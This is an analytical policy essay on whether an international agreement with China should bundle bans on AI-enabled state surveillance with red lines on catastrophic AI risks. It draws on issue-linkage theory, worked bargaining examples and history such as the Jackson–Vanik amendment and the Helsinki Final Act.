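# Surveillance bans, catastrophic AI red lines and the prospects of agreement with China

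## What would be bundled, and the argument against it

An AI red line is a prohibition, meant to hold in all circumstances, on a use of AI or a behaviour of an AI system. Researchers and campaigners have argued since 2023 that some things AI can do are too dangerous to permit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign that began in September 2025, asks governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026. Some proposed red lines would stop AI systems from helping people build biological weapons or from copying themselves without permission. Others would stop governments from using AI to watch and rate their own populations. Some campaigners want both kinds in a single international agreement.

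Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, so an agreement on catastrophic AI risks would have a large gap without China. But the Chinese government also uses AI to monitor its own citizens. If it would sign the prohibitions on catastrophe but never the ones on surveillance, putting both in one text might mean getting neither. This argument rests on four factual claims and a value judgement, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

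### Who gives something up

Writers on red lines usually sort them into bans on uses and bans on behaviours. Use bans apply to deployers and users, and limit what they may do with an AI system even if the system is able to do it. Behaviour bans apply to designers, who must build a system that will not do the prohibited thing even when a user instructs it to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains this division with examples.

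Surveillance bans restrict how AI is used. The Global Call's examples include a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which echoes a 2021 UNESCO recommendation. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bars systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated part of their life or out of proportion to what they did. A narrower clause gathered support at a closed-door meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The clause would forbid using AI to monitor, profile or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression.

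The Global Call also supplies sample wording for catastrophic red lines. One clause would prohibit deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. Another would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a third would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

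The surveillance clauses would restrain a government's own police and security services, whereas the catastrophic clauses would mostly restrain the companies that train models and, through them, the criminals or terrorists who might misuse the result. But states run AI laboratories and armies too, and a ban on self-replicating systems would cover those. Beijing has also accepted at least one limit that applies only to states, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each government thought the policy a good idea anyway. A surveillance ban is different because it would prohibit something the state wants to keep doing.

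(Surveillance can also turn up as a behaviour, which causes some confusion. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors list "no unauthorized surveillance" among things an AI system must never do, such as spying through webcams to complete a task for its user. A government could accept that rule without giving up a single camera, since it authorises its own surveillance. "Surveillance ban" here means a ban on the use, one that binds the state.)

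The victims also differ. State surveillance mainly harms the people that state rules, so a foreign government loses little directly if its treaty partner cheats on a surveillance ban. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control could kill people anywhere, including citizens of the country that let it happen. This gives Beijing a selfish reason to want catastrophic red lines that it lacks for a surveillance ban.

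The two kinds of ban also differ in how they can be verified. A laboratory can test before release whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody can test in advance what a police force will do with a camera network. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast after sorting 127 prohibitions from jurisdictions other than the United States and China: 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Catastrophic red lines are also less established than surveillance bans in this set. Twelve of the prohibitions concern surveillance and one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

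Testing does not settle everything either. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, which makes it easier to define than, say, "power-seeking", but according to the post on the OECD site, developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay inside any given line. Russell and his co-authors admit that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define clearly, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user already knows. The catastrophic clauses therefore have only a relative advantage, which is that an inspector can examine the model, and a company can hand it over without opening the state's police files.

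### One suspect and a whole city

Mass surveillance here means monitoring whole populations or public spaces without individual suspicion. No international text defines it precisely for AI, and a definition is hard to draft. For example, suppose the police want to find one man, so they run face-recognition software on a city's cameras until he walks past one. They suspect him individually, but the software can find him only by also scanning everyone else who walks past, none of whom they suspect.

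European law allows a version of this search. Article 5 generally forbids police to identify people live and at a distance in public spaces, but one of its three exceptions lets them locate a person suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, with limits on time, place and persons. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The European Commission's guidelines, as described in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, rule out using it to find a shoplifter or to see which criminals turn up at a busy festival.

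If nobody knows where the man is, a judge might still find that the whole city is the smallest area that will do. Legal scholars writing in Verfassungsblog call the exceptions vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* warns that practice may differ between member states, because each must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

London's police go further and look for everyone on a watchlist. The High Court upheld their policy on 21 April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, after the software mistook him for his brother. Neither claimant argued that live facial recognition is illegal in principle, The Record reported, but Thompson said he would appeal to protect Londoners from its use for mass surveillance. The campaign group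 Big Brother Watch complains in *Facial recognition fight* that the policy defines "crime hotspots" so broadly that the police can scan people across the vast majority of the city.

A treaty would have to draw this line for governments that trust each other far less than Londoners trust their courts. Under a loose definition, every government could describe its cameras as a search for suspects, sign, and change nothing. A strict definition would cover London's cameras as well as Beijing's. Either would be hard to inspect, because the cameras look the same whether police are using them to find one murderer or ten thousand dissidents. To tell the difference, a foreign inspector would have to read the watchlist and the data police store about everyone else. The London meeting's narrower clause is based on the purpose of the monitoring, which avoids having to set a limit on the number of faces,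 but a government can misstate its purpose.

### Bundling, linkage, tracks and stages

Bundling means putting both sets of prohibitions in one text that a state must accept or refuse as a whole. Issue linkage is the broader practice of making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another, whether or not both are in the same text. MacCarthy and Schonander reject one such linkage, in which Washington would let China buy more powerful chips in return for limits on the models that Chinese companies publish openly.

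Negotiators can also use separate tracks, with different forums or texts, so that failure in one does not stop the other. MacCarthy and Schonander want this for export controls, which they would keep out of the US–China talks on AI risk altogether. Staging means agreeing on one set of prohibitions first, with a planned route to the other. Without that route, a first agreement that omitted surveillance would include no plan to address it later. States have usually begun with narrow risk reduction and expanded from there, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

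Endorsing a declaration is a much smaller step than accepting a legal duty. A state that ignores a declaration it endorsed may suffer politically, but it breaks no law. China endorsed UNESCO's nonbinding call to prohibit mass surveillance, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was also a declaration, so neither shows how Beijing would respond to a treaty.

### The argument in full

The case against bundling needs four factual premises:

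1. Beijing would accept binding catastrophic red lines if other governments offered them alone.
2. Beijing would refuse binding limits on its own surveillance.
3. Refusing part of the package means refusing all of it.
4. No concession would change this, and nothing else would have blocked the deal anyway.

If all four hold, adding the surveillance ban causes the loss of catastrophic red lines that governments would otherwise have had.

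Premise 1 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Chinese officials do speak of limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a 2023 warning to the UN Security Council from China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries and found fairly strong overlap on weapons-related risks. But it found much less Chinese discussion of self-replication, and one Chinese standard that mentioned chemical and biological weapons dropped the passage in a later draft. Even where the two countries share a concern, China may not sign an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*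 predicts that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control, which it distrusts.

Premise 2 looks safer, although the direct evidence is thin. Privacy was the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap as weak, but privacy covers much more than state surveillance. The plainest warning comes from Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written before the first official talks, which says that any American attempt to use the talks to condemn China's domestic governance would push the dialogue "into a cul-de-sac". That forecast is about condemnation during talks, and China might or might not respond differently to a rule that bound Washington equally.

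Premise 3 is true of a bundle by definition, so the question is whether negotiators must offer one. Treaties can allow reservations, optional protocols or a national security exemption, and any of these would let a state accept part of the package, though little of the surveillance ban might remain. As for premise 4, Beijing might accept the ban in exchange for something it wants more. The deal might also have failed without the ban. If Washington will not sign binding limits on AI either, the surveillance clause would not be the reason they failed. MacCarthy and Schonander advise both governments against aiming for a treaty.

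Even with all four premises in place, it does not follow that surveillance should stay out. That takes a premise about value: the catastrophic red lines must be worth more than whatever is lost by omitting the ban. Let *p* be the chance that Beijing accepts catastrophic red lines alone and *q* the chance that it accepts the whole package. Let *C* be the worth of the catastrophic red lines, *S* the worth of the surveillance ban, and *L* the harm done by silence, since an agreement that omits surveillance may seem to approve of it (the legitimation objection). Leaving surveillance out is then the better choice if

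*p*(*C* − *L*) > *q*(*C* + *S*).

If the four premises hold completely, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and the condition simplifies to *C* > *L*. The value of the surveillance ban doesn't matter in this case, because Beijing would never sign a text that included it. It does matter if the premises are less certain. At *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, for example, omitting the ban is better only if 2*C* > *S* + 3*L*. If Beijing is as unlikely to sign the short text as the long one, omitting the ban gains nothing.

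The formula assigns no value to an agreement without China. This is roughly right for loss of control, since participants at the London meeting saw US–China coordination as a prerequisite for any universal red line. But a surveillance ban would protect people in every country that kept it, whatever China did. Someone who accepts the whole argument against bundling therefore still has a reason to pursue the ban elsewhere.

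Pressure to include surveillance comes from the organisers of the Global Call and from rights groups. The organisers name mass surveillance among their examples, although the six risk areas on which their workshops converged omit it. The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) insists that pursuing AI guardrails must not mean ignoring Chinese surveillance. Pressure to exclude it comes mainly from policy analysts, among them the Brookings writers and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), who want US–China talks confined to a few extreme risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts its proposed treaty to that one danger.

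Eight cases bear on the factual premises. The red-line statements that Chinese scientists signed and the US–China talks of 2024 to 2026 test premise 1, and the talks also show what else might block a deal. The UNESCO recommendation tests premise 2, because Beijing endorsed a surveillance ban in a text that did not bind it. European rules that exempt national security test premise 3. Three earlier attempts to tie human rights to other agreements test premises 3 and 4 together, because they show whether the target government walked away from everything and whether any concession brought it back. The US government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop a restriction on domestic mass surveillance from a defence contract, tests premise 4 from the American side, because Washington may also object to a ban. The value premise depends more on how much harm silence about surveillance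 does, both inside China and in the countries that buy its surveillance technology.

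## How adding an issue can make or block a deal

Part of premise 4 is that no concession would persuade Beijing to accept a package containing a surveillance ban. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied when a concession on one issue can secure agreement on another. Their work supports bundling issues under some conditions and counts against it under others.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, gave the hopeful account of issue linkage as a form of trade. Suppose one country wants access to its neighbour's fishing grounds and the neighbour wants lower tariffs. Each would lose a little by agreeing to the other's request, so each refuses when the issues come up separately. If they negotiate over both at once, each can give up what it cares about less to get what it cares about more.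 Tollison and Willett contrasted this with most of the linkages that made the news, in which a country with a strong bargaining position on one issue tried to use it to win something on another.

In the fishing example, neither issue would succeed alone. The AI case is different if premise 1 is right, because both sides would already accept the catastrophic red lines. With no deadlock to break, a surveillance ban would be an extra demand, and China would want something more in return.

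*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when negotiators add or subtract issues and parties. Adding an issue or a party can create a zone of possible agreement (a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal) where none existed, but it can also shrink or destroy one. Governments that want a surveillance ban could adopt one among themselves and still seek an agreement with China on catastrophic AI red lines.

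The reason for linking the issues also matters. Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980) distinguished tactical linkage, which joins unrelated issues to extract a concession, from substantive linkage, which joins issues because governments have come to share an understanding of how they are connected. Between these he put "fragmented" linkage, which holds together a coalition whose members want different things. Bundled AI red lines look closest to fragmented linkage, because the main connection between the two sets of prohibitions is that some campaigns call for both.

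Haas thought that negotiators on the Law of the Sea had packaged their issues too early, since the issues were "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), the blog post that quotes him, says he was wrong. Haas's objection could also apply to a package of prohibitions that have only AI in common. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports that Haas also found that governments cooperate more easily on tasks they can separate from national power and status. Surveillance is hard to separate from these because the Chinese government uses it to keep control at home. But advanced AI is a source of national power too, so Haas's finding is also a reason to doubt premise 1.

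### A worked example

Suppose each side scores a deal in points, where zero means having no deal. The numbers below are hypothetical, and "the West" stands for the governments that want both sets of limits.

| Deal | West | China |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic limits alone | +6 | +4 |
| Surveillance limits alone | +3 | −9 |
| Both | +9 | −5 |
| Both, plus a concession to China | +5 | +2 |

China accepts the catastrophic limits on their own but refuses the bundle, which would leave it 5 points worse off than no deal. The West then adds a concession that raises China's score by 7 and lowers its own by 4. Both sides are now better off than with no deal, so both could sign.

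But both would do better with the catastrophic limits alone. The West would have 6 points instead of 5, and China 4 instead of 2. This means bundling can be a mistake even if premise 4 is false. Beijing would accept the package in return for the concession, but the West should not offer it.

The result changes if the West cares more about surveillance. Suppose it values surveillance limits at +12 and can transfer to China something both sides value equally. Without a transfer, the bundle gives the West 18 and China −5. A transfer worth 10 changes these to 8 and 5, and both sides then prefer the bundle to catastrophic limits alone. The same is true of any transfer worth between 9 and 12. Below 9, China would prefer catastrophic limits alone, and above 12 the West would.

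To put this generally, let *g* be the West's gain from the surveillance limits and *h* the harm they do to China. Let each point that the West gives up be worth *r* points to China. The West will pay less than *g* for the limits, and China needs more than *h* to accept them. Adding them can therefore make both sides better off than the catastrophic limits alone only if

*r* × *g* > *h*.

In the first version, *r* is 7/4, because the West loses 4 from the concession and China gains 7. The West values surveillance limits at 3 (*g*), so the largest concession it would willingly make is worth 5.25 to China, well short of the 9 needed. At that exchange rate, the West would have to value the limits above about 5.1 for a deal to be possible. In the second version, *r* is 1, and the largest concession the West would willingly make is worth 12 to China, which is more than the 9 needed.

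This condition does not include the value of the catastrophic limits, which matters only for the easier test of whether the bundle beats no deal at all. The first package passed that test because the West was giving up some of its gain from catastrophe prevention in exchange for surveillance limits that it valued at 3. A government could agree to such a package and announce that it had won on both issues, even though it could have done better.

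Someone who takes the legitimation objection seriously would give the short deal a lower score for the West. If omitting surveillance lowers that score by 2 points, to 4, the West prefers the bundle with the concession, which is worth 5 to it. China still prefers the short deal, so the two would disagree about the format before they negotiated the contents.

It is also hard to say what China would be offered in return. Access to advanced chips is the obvious candidate, but chips would speed up Chinese AI development, and a government worried about catastrophic AI might count that as a loss of far more than 4.

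### Sweeteners and demands

There is evidence that linkage can work. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade cooperation made agreement more likely. Including the failures was important because a study of signed treaties alone would miss the packages that collapsed. But trade was an inducement in these talks, like the concession worth 7 in the worked example, whereas a surveillance ban is the demand that the concession has to compensate for.

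Farm trade is a closer comparison, because one side was asking for something the other did not want to give. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) analysed American negotiations with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999. Both protected their farmers and resisted change, but they opened their agricultural markets further when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods. Davis argues that linkage counteracts resistance at home by raising the stakes. Car exporters, for example, have more reason to care about beef quotas if a dispute over beef threatens a deal on cars. Davis also argues that international institutions make the link believable.

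Chinese AI companies might similarly lobby for a package that gave them better chips. But the opponents in Davis's cases were farmers, whom a government can overrule or compensate. The opponents of a surveillance ban would include the police and security ministries, which are part of the government that has to sign the deal.

*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) calls the evidence on whether linkage in general succeeds mixed. It cites Tomz (2004), who found little support for the idea that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) models "tie-in", a requirement that any agreement cover several issues at once, which is close to what bundling means here. In the model, tie-in can help or hinder a joint agreement among many countries.

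### Bluffs and threats

The worked example assumes that each side knows the other's scores. In practice, the West would have to guess how many points China would lose from a surveillance ban. Suppose it thinks that losses of 9 and 2 are equally likely. If the loss is 2, the bundle is worth 2 points to China even without a concession, and China would sign it if it had no other offer. If the loss is 9, China would refuse. Offering only the bundle would therefore give the West 9 points half the time and zero the other half, an average of 4.5, while the short deal would give it 6 for certain. The bundle has the higher average only if the chance of the smaller loss is above two-thirds.

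Proposing the bundle first, with the short deal as a fallback, gives China a reason to refuse, because it can anticipate the fallback. Even if surveillance limits would reduce the deal's value to China by only 2 points, the short deal is worth 4 points to it and the bundle only 2, so it refuses and waits. Its refusal then doesn't show how much value it would really lose from the limits, and the proposal may sour the talks.

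Asking Beijing directly doesn't solve this either, because a government that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses. Jepsen's *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, a thesis on the UN climate talks, reports that pessimists about linkage expect parties to behave this way, withholding information and taking the negotiations hostage. By contrast, a government that planned to ignore a surveillance ban would lose little by signing and would accept little compensation. Since outsiders would struggle to inspect compliance, quick agreement from Beijing might be a worse sign than a long argument about compensation.

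To keep the two issues tied together, the West would have to convince China that the short deal is not available. When the West values surveillance limits at 12, it has to compensate China with more than 9 if China can hold out for the short deal, but this threat lowers the amount to a little more than 5 by making the alternative no deal. The difference of 4 is what the short deal is worth to China. But carrying out the threat means giving up the short deal, which is worth 6 to the West. China can reasonably doubt that Western governments would refuse protection against engineered pandemics because China would not also accept surveillance limits.

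Richard Nixon had an easier threat to make, because the United States still occupied Okinawa and Japan wanted it back. Musgrave describes how Nixon and Henry Kissinger got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to Okinawa's return. Musgrave thinks of such cases as a superior state giving an ultimatum to an inferior one, which is a poor description of the United States and China today. Nixon resisted pressure to use similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles also threatened American producers.

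A government can make a threat more believable by limiting its own ability to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a negotiator may gain power from being visibly unable to concede, for example because a law forbids it. Congress limited presidents in this way with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which linked trade benefits to emigration. Schelling also warned that a negotiator may become stuck with a position that the other side cannot accept.

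### Votes at home

The best argument for bundling a surveillance ban with the red lines may be that a Western government might need the ban to get the agreement through its own legislature, which has little to do with persuading China.

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Governments bargain with each other, and each then has to get the result accepted at home. Putnam calls the agreements that would pass at home a government's win-set. Any deal has to fall inside both sides' win-sets, and since both must ratify the same text, neither can amend it afterwards without reopening the talks. Ratification here can mean a formal vote, such as the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate, or the consent of an army or a ministry. In this sense Beijing also has to ratify a treaty, even though Chinese voters can't reject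 it.

Suppose a treaty with only catastrophic AI red lines would get 62 votes in the Senate, five short of the 67 it needs if every senator votes. Adding a surveillance clause wins eight senators who worry about civil liberties and loses two who worry about its effect on policing. The treaty now has 68 votes, but Beijing refuses it, so neither version can take effect.

Opponents of bundling might blame the surveillance clause for this outcome, but they would be wrong. Without the clause, the treaty would have died in the Senate. In the formula from the previous section, *p* should be the chance that the short text survives on both sides, and here it is zero. A concession might bring Beijing back, but if the concession is access to chips it may lose more senators than the clause won. (The president could avoid the Senate by choosing an executive agreement or a nonbinding text, in which case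 the extra votes matter less.)

US trade policy gives some idea of how many votes the clause would bring. Since the 1990s, US governments have added environmental rules to trade agreements, partly to win over environmentalists. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee collected the positions of 32 environmental groups on these agreements between 2002 and 2023. Some groups came to support the agreements, but others did not, even when the rules were precise and open to formal dispute settlement. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth did not endorse the agreement with Peru, although the Bush administration had committed to including seven environmental treaties in its trade deals.

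The groups that supported linkage tended to have close ties to international organisations, which could supply information about violations and help press for enforcement. Lee concludes that groups support a linkage when they think they can get it enforced. By that standard, it would be hard to persuade rights groups to support a surveillance ban, because it is so difficult to inspect. They might decide that a clause China could sign and ignore was worse than no clause.

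The need for extra votes also depends on how much people fear having no treaty. Putnam points out that fewer agreements can win ratification when failing to agree would do people at home little harm. A senator who expects AI to help terrorists build a biological weapon within a few years will probably vote for a treaty that doesn't restrict surveillance. If such fears spread, the case for adding a surveillance ban to win ratification gets weaker.

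An agreement can also fail because of who drafts it. Putnam notes that the group most interested in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each group writes the part it cares about, the combined text will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. A campaign in which rights groups write the surveillance clause and safety researchers write everything else could easily produce such a text.

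Domestic politics can also make a package deal easier to reach. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. The three governments kept almost all of these promises. According to Putnam, they could do so because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding but could not have won it alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, for example, "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. The foreign deal creates an option that domestic bargaining could not provide, such as more export jobs, and some opponents change their votes to get it.

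A surveillance ban could work like this only if some influential people in Beijing already wanted limits on surveillance and were looking for an excuse to adopt them. Red lines on catastrophic AI risks seem more promising in this respect, because Chinese officials have at least asked publicly for AI to stay under control.

### Signs to look for

Nobody can observe *g*, *h* or a win-set directly. But negotiators and outsiders can look for evidence of whether a surveillance clause is helping or blocking:

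- Beijing names a price. If it asks for chips or lower tariffs in return for limits on surveillance, it is bargaining over them, and linkage has a chance. A flat refusal to discuss the subject suggests that the cost is too high to cover, although a refusal in the first week may only be a bluff.
- Western governments offer to pay. A government that condemns Chinese surveillance but won't give up anything to limit it probably values the limits closer to 3 than to 12.
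- Some Chinese officials or companies argue for limits for their own reasons, and find foreign pressure useful. If everyone with influence in Beijing is opposed, the package lacks the support that made Bonn possible.
- Enough legislators say that they would vote for the treaty with the clause and against it without. It is a bad sign if the clause's sponsors would oppose the treaty either way, because they may have added it to kill the deal.
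- Rights groups endorse the actual text, including its enforcement. Support for the general idea of a ban says little about the votes that a particular clause would bring.
- Negotiators take the clause out and the talks start moving. This is the strongest evidence that the clause was the obstacle. If the talks remain stuck, something else was blocking them.

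## Three earlier attempts to tie human rights to other agreements

The United States has twice made trade with a communist government depend on how that government treated its own citizens. The Soviet Union refused the terms in 1975. China met only some of the conditions, and in 1994 the United States dropped the rest and renewed China's trade status anyway. Between these two episodes, the Soviet Union signed a declaration at Helsinki that put human rights in the same list as the European borders it wanted other states to recognise. All three cases test premise 3, that a government which refuses the rights part of a package must refuse the whole package. They are also relevant to premise 4, since the other side had something to gain by agreeing each time.

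### An arms deal with no rights terms

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed in Moscow in May 1972 to limit nuclear arms. A treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and a separate agreement barred both countries from deploying more offensive strategic weapons for five years. Neither contained human-rights terms. The two governments also signed a statement of Basic Principles, which endorsed non-interference in each other's internal affairs.

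Each side accepted limits because the other's limits made it safer. In *Gromyko on Kissinger*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, remembered the talks as businesslike and said each minister could assume that the other wanted an agreement, because "otherwise he wouldn't be there". Premise 1 assumes the same situation for catastrophic AI red lines. Nobody proposed a rights clause in 1972, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have prevented the treaty. But the case does show that two hostile governments could agree on binding limits to their most dangerous weapons without settling how either should treat its citizens.

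The same summit led to a trade deal. The Senate Finance Committee's *Background Materials Relating to the United States-Soviet Union Commercial Agreements* (1974) calls the commercial agreements of 1972 and 1973 "the offspring" of the Basic Principles. Congress attached its human-rights condition to the trade deal but not to the arms agreements.

### Jackson–Vanik: trade for emigration

In October 1972 the Soviet Union promised to repay $722 million of its wartime debt, and Nixon promised to ask Congress to give Soviet goods "most-favoured-nation" status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that the United States charges most of its trading partners. Two months earlier, the Soviet government had started charging educated emigrants for their degrees. The fee could reach the equivalent of several tens of thousands of dollars (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*), and it fell mainly on Jews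 who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to withhold the trade status and government-backed credit from communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating or charged them more than a nominal tax to leave.

The amendment had some effect before it became law. In March 1973, when 75 senators and 272 representatives were sponsoring it, Soviet authorities let 44 educated Jews leave without paying the tax. A Soviet journalist with KGB connections then reported that the state would stop enforcing the tax, according to Korey's *Jackson-Vanik*, a history that favours the amendment. Jackson welcomed the news but kept pursuing the amendment, because Moscow could bring the tax back or refuse people permission to leave.

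Jackson and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, eventually settled on an exchange of letters, dated 18 October 1974, that described how Soviet emigration practice would ease. Eight days later Gromyko wrote to Kissinger that the letters gave a "distorted impression" and that Moscow had given no assurances. Kissinger testified to the Senate in December without mentioning Gromyko's letter, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. He did tell the senators that Moscow would repudiate any claim that an agreement existed. The senators passed the bill, and five days later the Soviet news agency published Gromyko's letter.

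President Gerald Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975. To give the Soviet Union its trade status through a waiver, he would have had to tell Congress that he had received assurances about emigration, and the waiver would have run out after 18 months unless he renewed it. On 14 January Kissinger announced that Moscow would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force (*Secretary Kissinger's News Conference of January 14*, Department of State Bulletin). The Soviet government had complained that the 1972 agreement promised the trade status unconditionally and that the new law interfered in its domestic affairs.

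The rights demand may not be the only reason the deal failed, because Congress had also reduced what Moscow stood to gain. A separate law capped American government loans to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. Kissinger called the cap "undoubtedly an important factor". JTA's *Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* reports that Vanik denied emigration was the cause, and more than 100 Soviet Jews blamed the cap in a letter described in JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*. Vanik had sponsored the amendment and Soviet Jews were meant to benefit from it, so neither wanted it to be blamed.

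The papers of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, provide better evidence. He gave Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller lunch on the day after the announcement. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1975) wrote that Kissinger told him Jackson had just offered to raise the cap to $1 billion. Kissinger said he had warned Jackson that this might not satisfy Moscow while the rest of the law stood, and Dobrynin told Kissinger he was right. An ambassador hoping for a better offer would have said the same, so more credit might still have worked. At the news conference, Kissinger said Moscow had compared what it would gain from trade with the intrusion into its affairs and "drew the balance sheet", so both the limit on credit and the intrusion may have mattered.

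Some of the amendment's supporters may have been happy to see the deal fail. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) says that Richard Perle, the Jackson aide who helped write the amendment, was determined to undermine détente, the relaxation of Cold War tension that Nixon and Kissinger were pursuing. Jackson's offer to raise the cap is some evidence that he did not share this aim, although he may have made the offer only to avoid blame.

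The quarrel did not spread beyond trade. Brezhnev wrote to Ford that the two countries should keep working on everything else, and at their lunch Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed the next arms agreement and the conference that would end at Helsinki. Moscow also had other customers and lenders, so it could do without the American deal. An FBI source reported that Dobrynin expected the Soviet Union to expand its trade with Western Europe and Asia "in a big way", according to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

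### Did the amendment help people leave?

Counts of Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union vary by source. The figures below for 1970 to 1975 come from a document in the Reagan Library, and the later ones from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | Moscow eases emigration |
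| 1972 | 31,300 | Moscow starts charging graduates who leave |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Moscow lets some graduates leave without paying |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress passes the amendment in December |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement in January |
| 1977 | 16,736 | |
| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | |
| 1980 | under 22,000 | |

Kissinger charged in JTA's *Congress Approval of Trade Act, Ex-Im Bank Law Showed It Didn't Understand* that Congress had given up its economic leverage and "sharply reduced Soviet emigration" by openly linking emigration to trade. Korey answered in JTA's *Emigration of Soviet Jews Is Part of the Atmosphere of Detente* that emigration had dropped months before the law passed. The table supports Korey on the dates, since emigration fell by 14,600 in 1974 and by about 7,000 in 1975. But Congress had been debating the amendment since 1972, and Moscow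 could have been reacting to the debate.

Dobrynin's record also makes the 1975 figure harder to interpret. According to it, Kissinger and Rockefeller advised him that Moscow should not let emigration rise for the moment, because a rise would encourage the opponents of détente. They wanted it to stay level so that they could tell Congress that the Soviet Union was not linking emigration to trade. If Dobrynin's account is accurate, the administration blamed the amendment for low emigration but was also asking Moscow not to increase it.

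Decades later Kissinger claimed that Jewish emigration never again reached 40,000 a year until the Soviet Union collapsed. The Forward's *'American Concern' Enabled Exodus* disputes this, and the 1979 figure contradicts it. But Moscow still had no American trade status in 1979, so the amendment's supporters can't say that year's emigration resulted from a completed bargain. They can argue that Moscow was hoping for a waiver. It got one in December 1990, after it had liberalised emigration so much that the White House (1990) expected 360,000 people to leave that year.

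Other governments accepted the condition that Moscow had refused. Presidents granted waivers to 25 countries between 1975 and 2005, according to Pregelj. China received most-favoured-nation status under the amendment in 1980 and had to pass the emigration test every year. Nobody in Washington challenged its status until after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Beijing doesn't seem to have minded an American human-rights condition, at least when it was easy to meet.

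### Helsinki: borders and rights in one text

The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly so that other states would accept Europe's postwar borders. The conference ended on 1 August 1975, when the leaders of 35 countries, including the United States and Canada, signed the Helsinki Final Act. The diplomats had sorted their subjects into "baskets". The first covered security, the second economic and scientific cooperation, and the third humanitarian matters such as reuniting families, travel and access to information.

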